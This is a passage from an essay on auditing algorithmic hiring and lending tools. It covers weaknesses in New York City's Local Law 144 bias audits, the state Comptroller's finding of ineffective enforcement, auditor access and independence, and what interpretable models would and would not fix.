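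The evidence that reviews are repeated is weaker. Of the 25 reports from 2023, Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for 13. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, but the law requires a new audit from anyone who continued. Even where two reports existed, it was hard to compare them, because they didn't state whether the tool had changed in between. Some of the 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 audits. An audit that does this may be on time, but it can't detect anything new. Several employers or auditors also posted the new report at the old report's web address, which erased the old report.

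Missing data created more uncertainty. In 83 percent of audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 percent of men and 45 percent of the applicants known to be women (90 of 200), which gives a ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the true rate for women would be 30 percent (90 of 300) and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27.

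Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published ratios and found that 70 percent could fall below 0.8 in the worst case, which they accept is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28 percent, which still makes a "0.9" published on its own on a company's website hard to rely on.

Some audits did not measure the employer's own decisions. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, or use test data when there is too little real data. In one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will usually differ little between groups, however the tool scores real applicants.

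The prescribed measure can also miss a disparity among the highest-scoring candidates. For tools that score candidates, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of those are men, it interviews 8 percent of the men and 2 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

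### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

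The department relied mainly on complaints, but few could reach it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 percent were misrouted. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, mention a caller who was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Most rejected applicants also have no way to know that a tool treated their group worse, so many cases would go unreported even if the hotline worked perfectly.

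The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, to research why complaints were so rare, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

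Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under this law and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. Their figures match DLA Piper's, though law firms also gain clients when companies worry about regulation.

Enforcement may have improved since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) describes a department with more money and staff and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine. The extra staff would help with hiring tools if Levine assigned some of them to look for missing or defective audits.

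The New York evidence shows that annual review can expose differences that outsiders would not otherwise have known about, but there is little sign that the reviews corrected anything. Without version numbers, nobody outside a company can tell whether it changed its tool after a bad result. The new state law gives employers a stronger reason to change a tool after a bad result, since a low ratio on their own website could help a plaintiff, but also a stronger reason to argue that the tool isn't covered.

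### Access, independence and skill

An auditor's findings depend on how much of the system the company lets her examine. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the usual pattern, in which internal teams can examine everything, hired outsiders get partial access, and independent researchers can only send inputs and read outputs. The people with the most access therefore also have the most to lose by criticising the system. Verma and colleagues add that companies rarely publish internal audits and that outsiders seldom find them credible.

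In 2024, Casper and colleagues called for deeper access and proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards to protect companies' secrets. For instance, an auditor might work on the company's premises or run tests through a system that prevents her from copying the model. Progress since then has been slow. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute ran evaluations on secure hardware that protected both sides' information, but the trial used only small models that were not in commercial use.

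In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Evaluators who are there every day could notice small changes that an annual visitor would miss. But both promises are voluntary, and a company that invites evaluators in may also be able to restrict what they see or publish. Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires that someone be able to act on what the evaluators report.

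Payment is another problem, because under Local Law 144 the employer hires the auditor, who may want the contract again next year. Gerchick and colleagues discuss the concern that auditors could choose the data or model version that gives the best result. One auditor in their sample awarded "passes" even to tools for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool on anything. Perhaps every tool deserved to pass, or perhaps employers don't publish failures, so readers learn little from a published pass.

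*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests several remedies: waiting periods before auditors can take jobs at companies they audited, disclosure of financial ties, and a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. For its two highest levels of assurance, it recommends that someone other than the company fund the audit. It also recommends that auditors draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. This last rule would require almost no extra resources, and would have helped the student investigators in New York, who had to treat silence as uninformative.

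Expertise in auditing AI is hard to acquire quickly, because AI auditors have few of the established standards and little of the training that auditors of company accounts can rely on. Agencies may also fail to use the expertise available to them. The New York department didn't consult experts in another city office, and hiring more specialists will help an agency only if it sends them cases.

### Which obstacles an interpretable model would remove

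A reviewer can spot a change in a readable model's rules without waiting for thousands of decisions. If last year's points card took off one point for a new job and this year's takes off two, she can see the difference before the bank uses the new card. She can't read a network's rules this way, but if the bank has stored both versions of the network, she can run the same 10,000 old applications through each and count the decisions that change. This removes most of the random variation in the table above, because both versions judge the same applicants.

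A readable model would also make it easier to judge whether an update is material. A bank could hardly describe twenty small cuts to the same group's points as unrelated if anyone could compare the twenty scorecards. Review would also require less skill, since a caseworker at a consumer agency can check a scorecard but not a neural network. Interpretability tools can help specialists choose what to test in language models, although the auditors who succeeded in Anthropic's hidden-objective game could also read the training data.

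Interpretability would not have solved most of New York's problems. According to Timko and Schmidt, the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results. Even an auditor who understands a points card perfectly can't calculate a ratio for women without knowing which applicants were women, and she can't learn from the card that the applicants have changed since last year. Understanding the card also doesn't make employers publish reports or ensure that hotline complaints reach the right staff.
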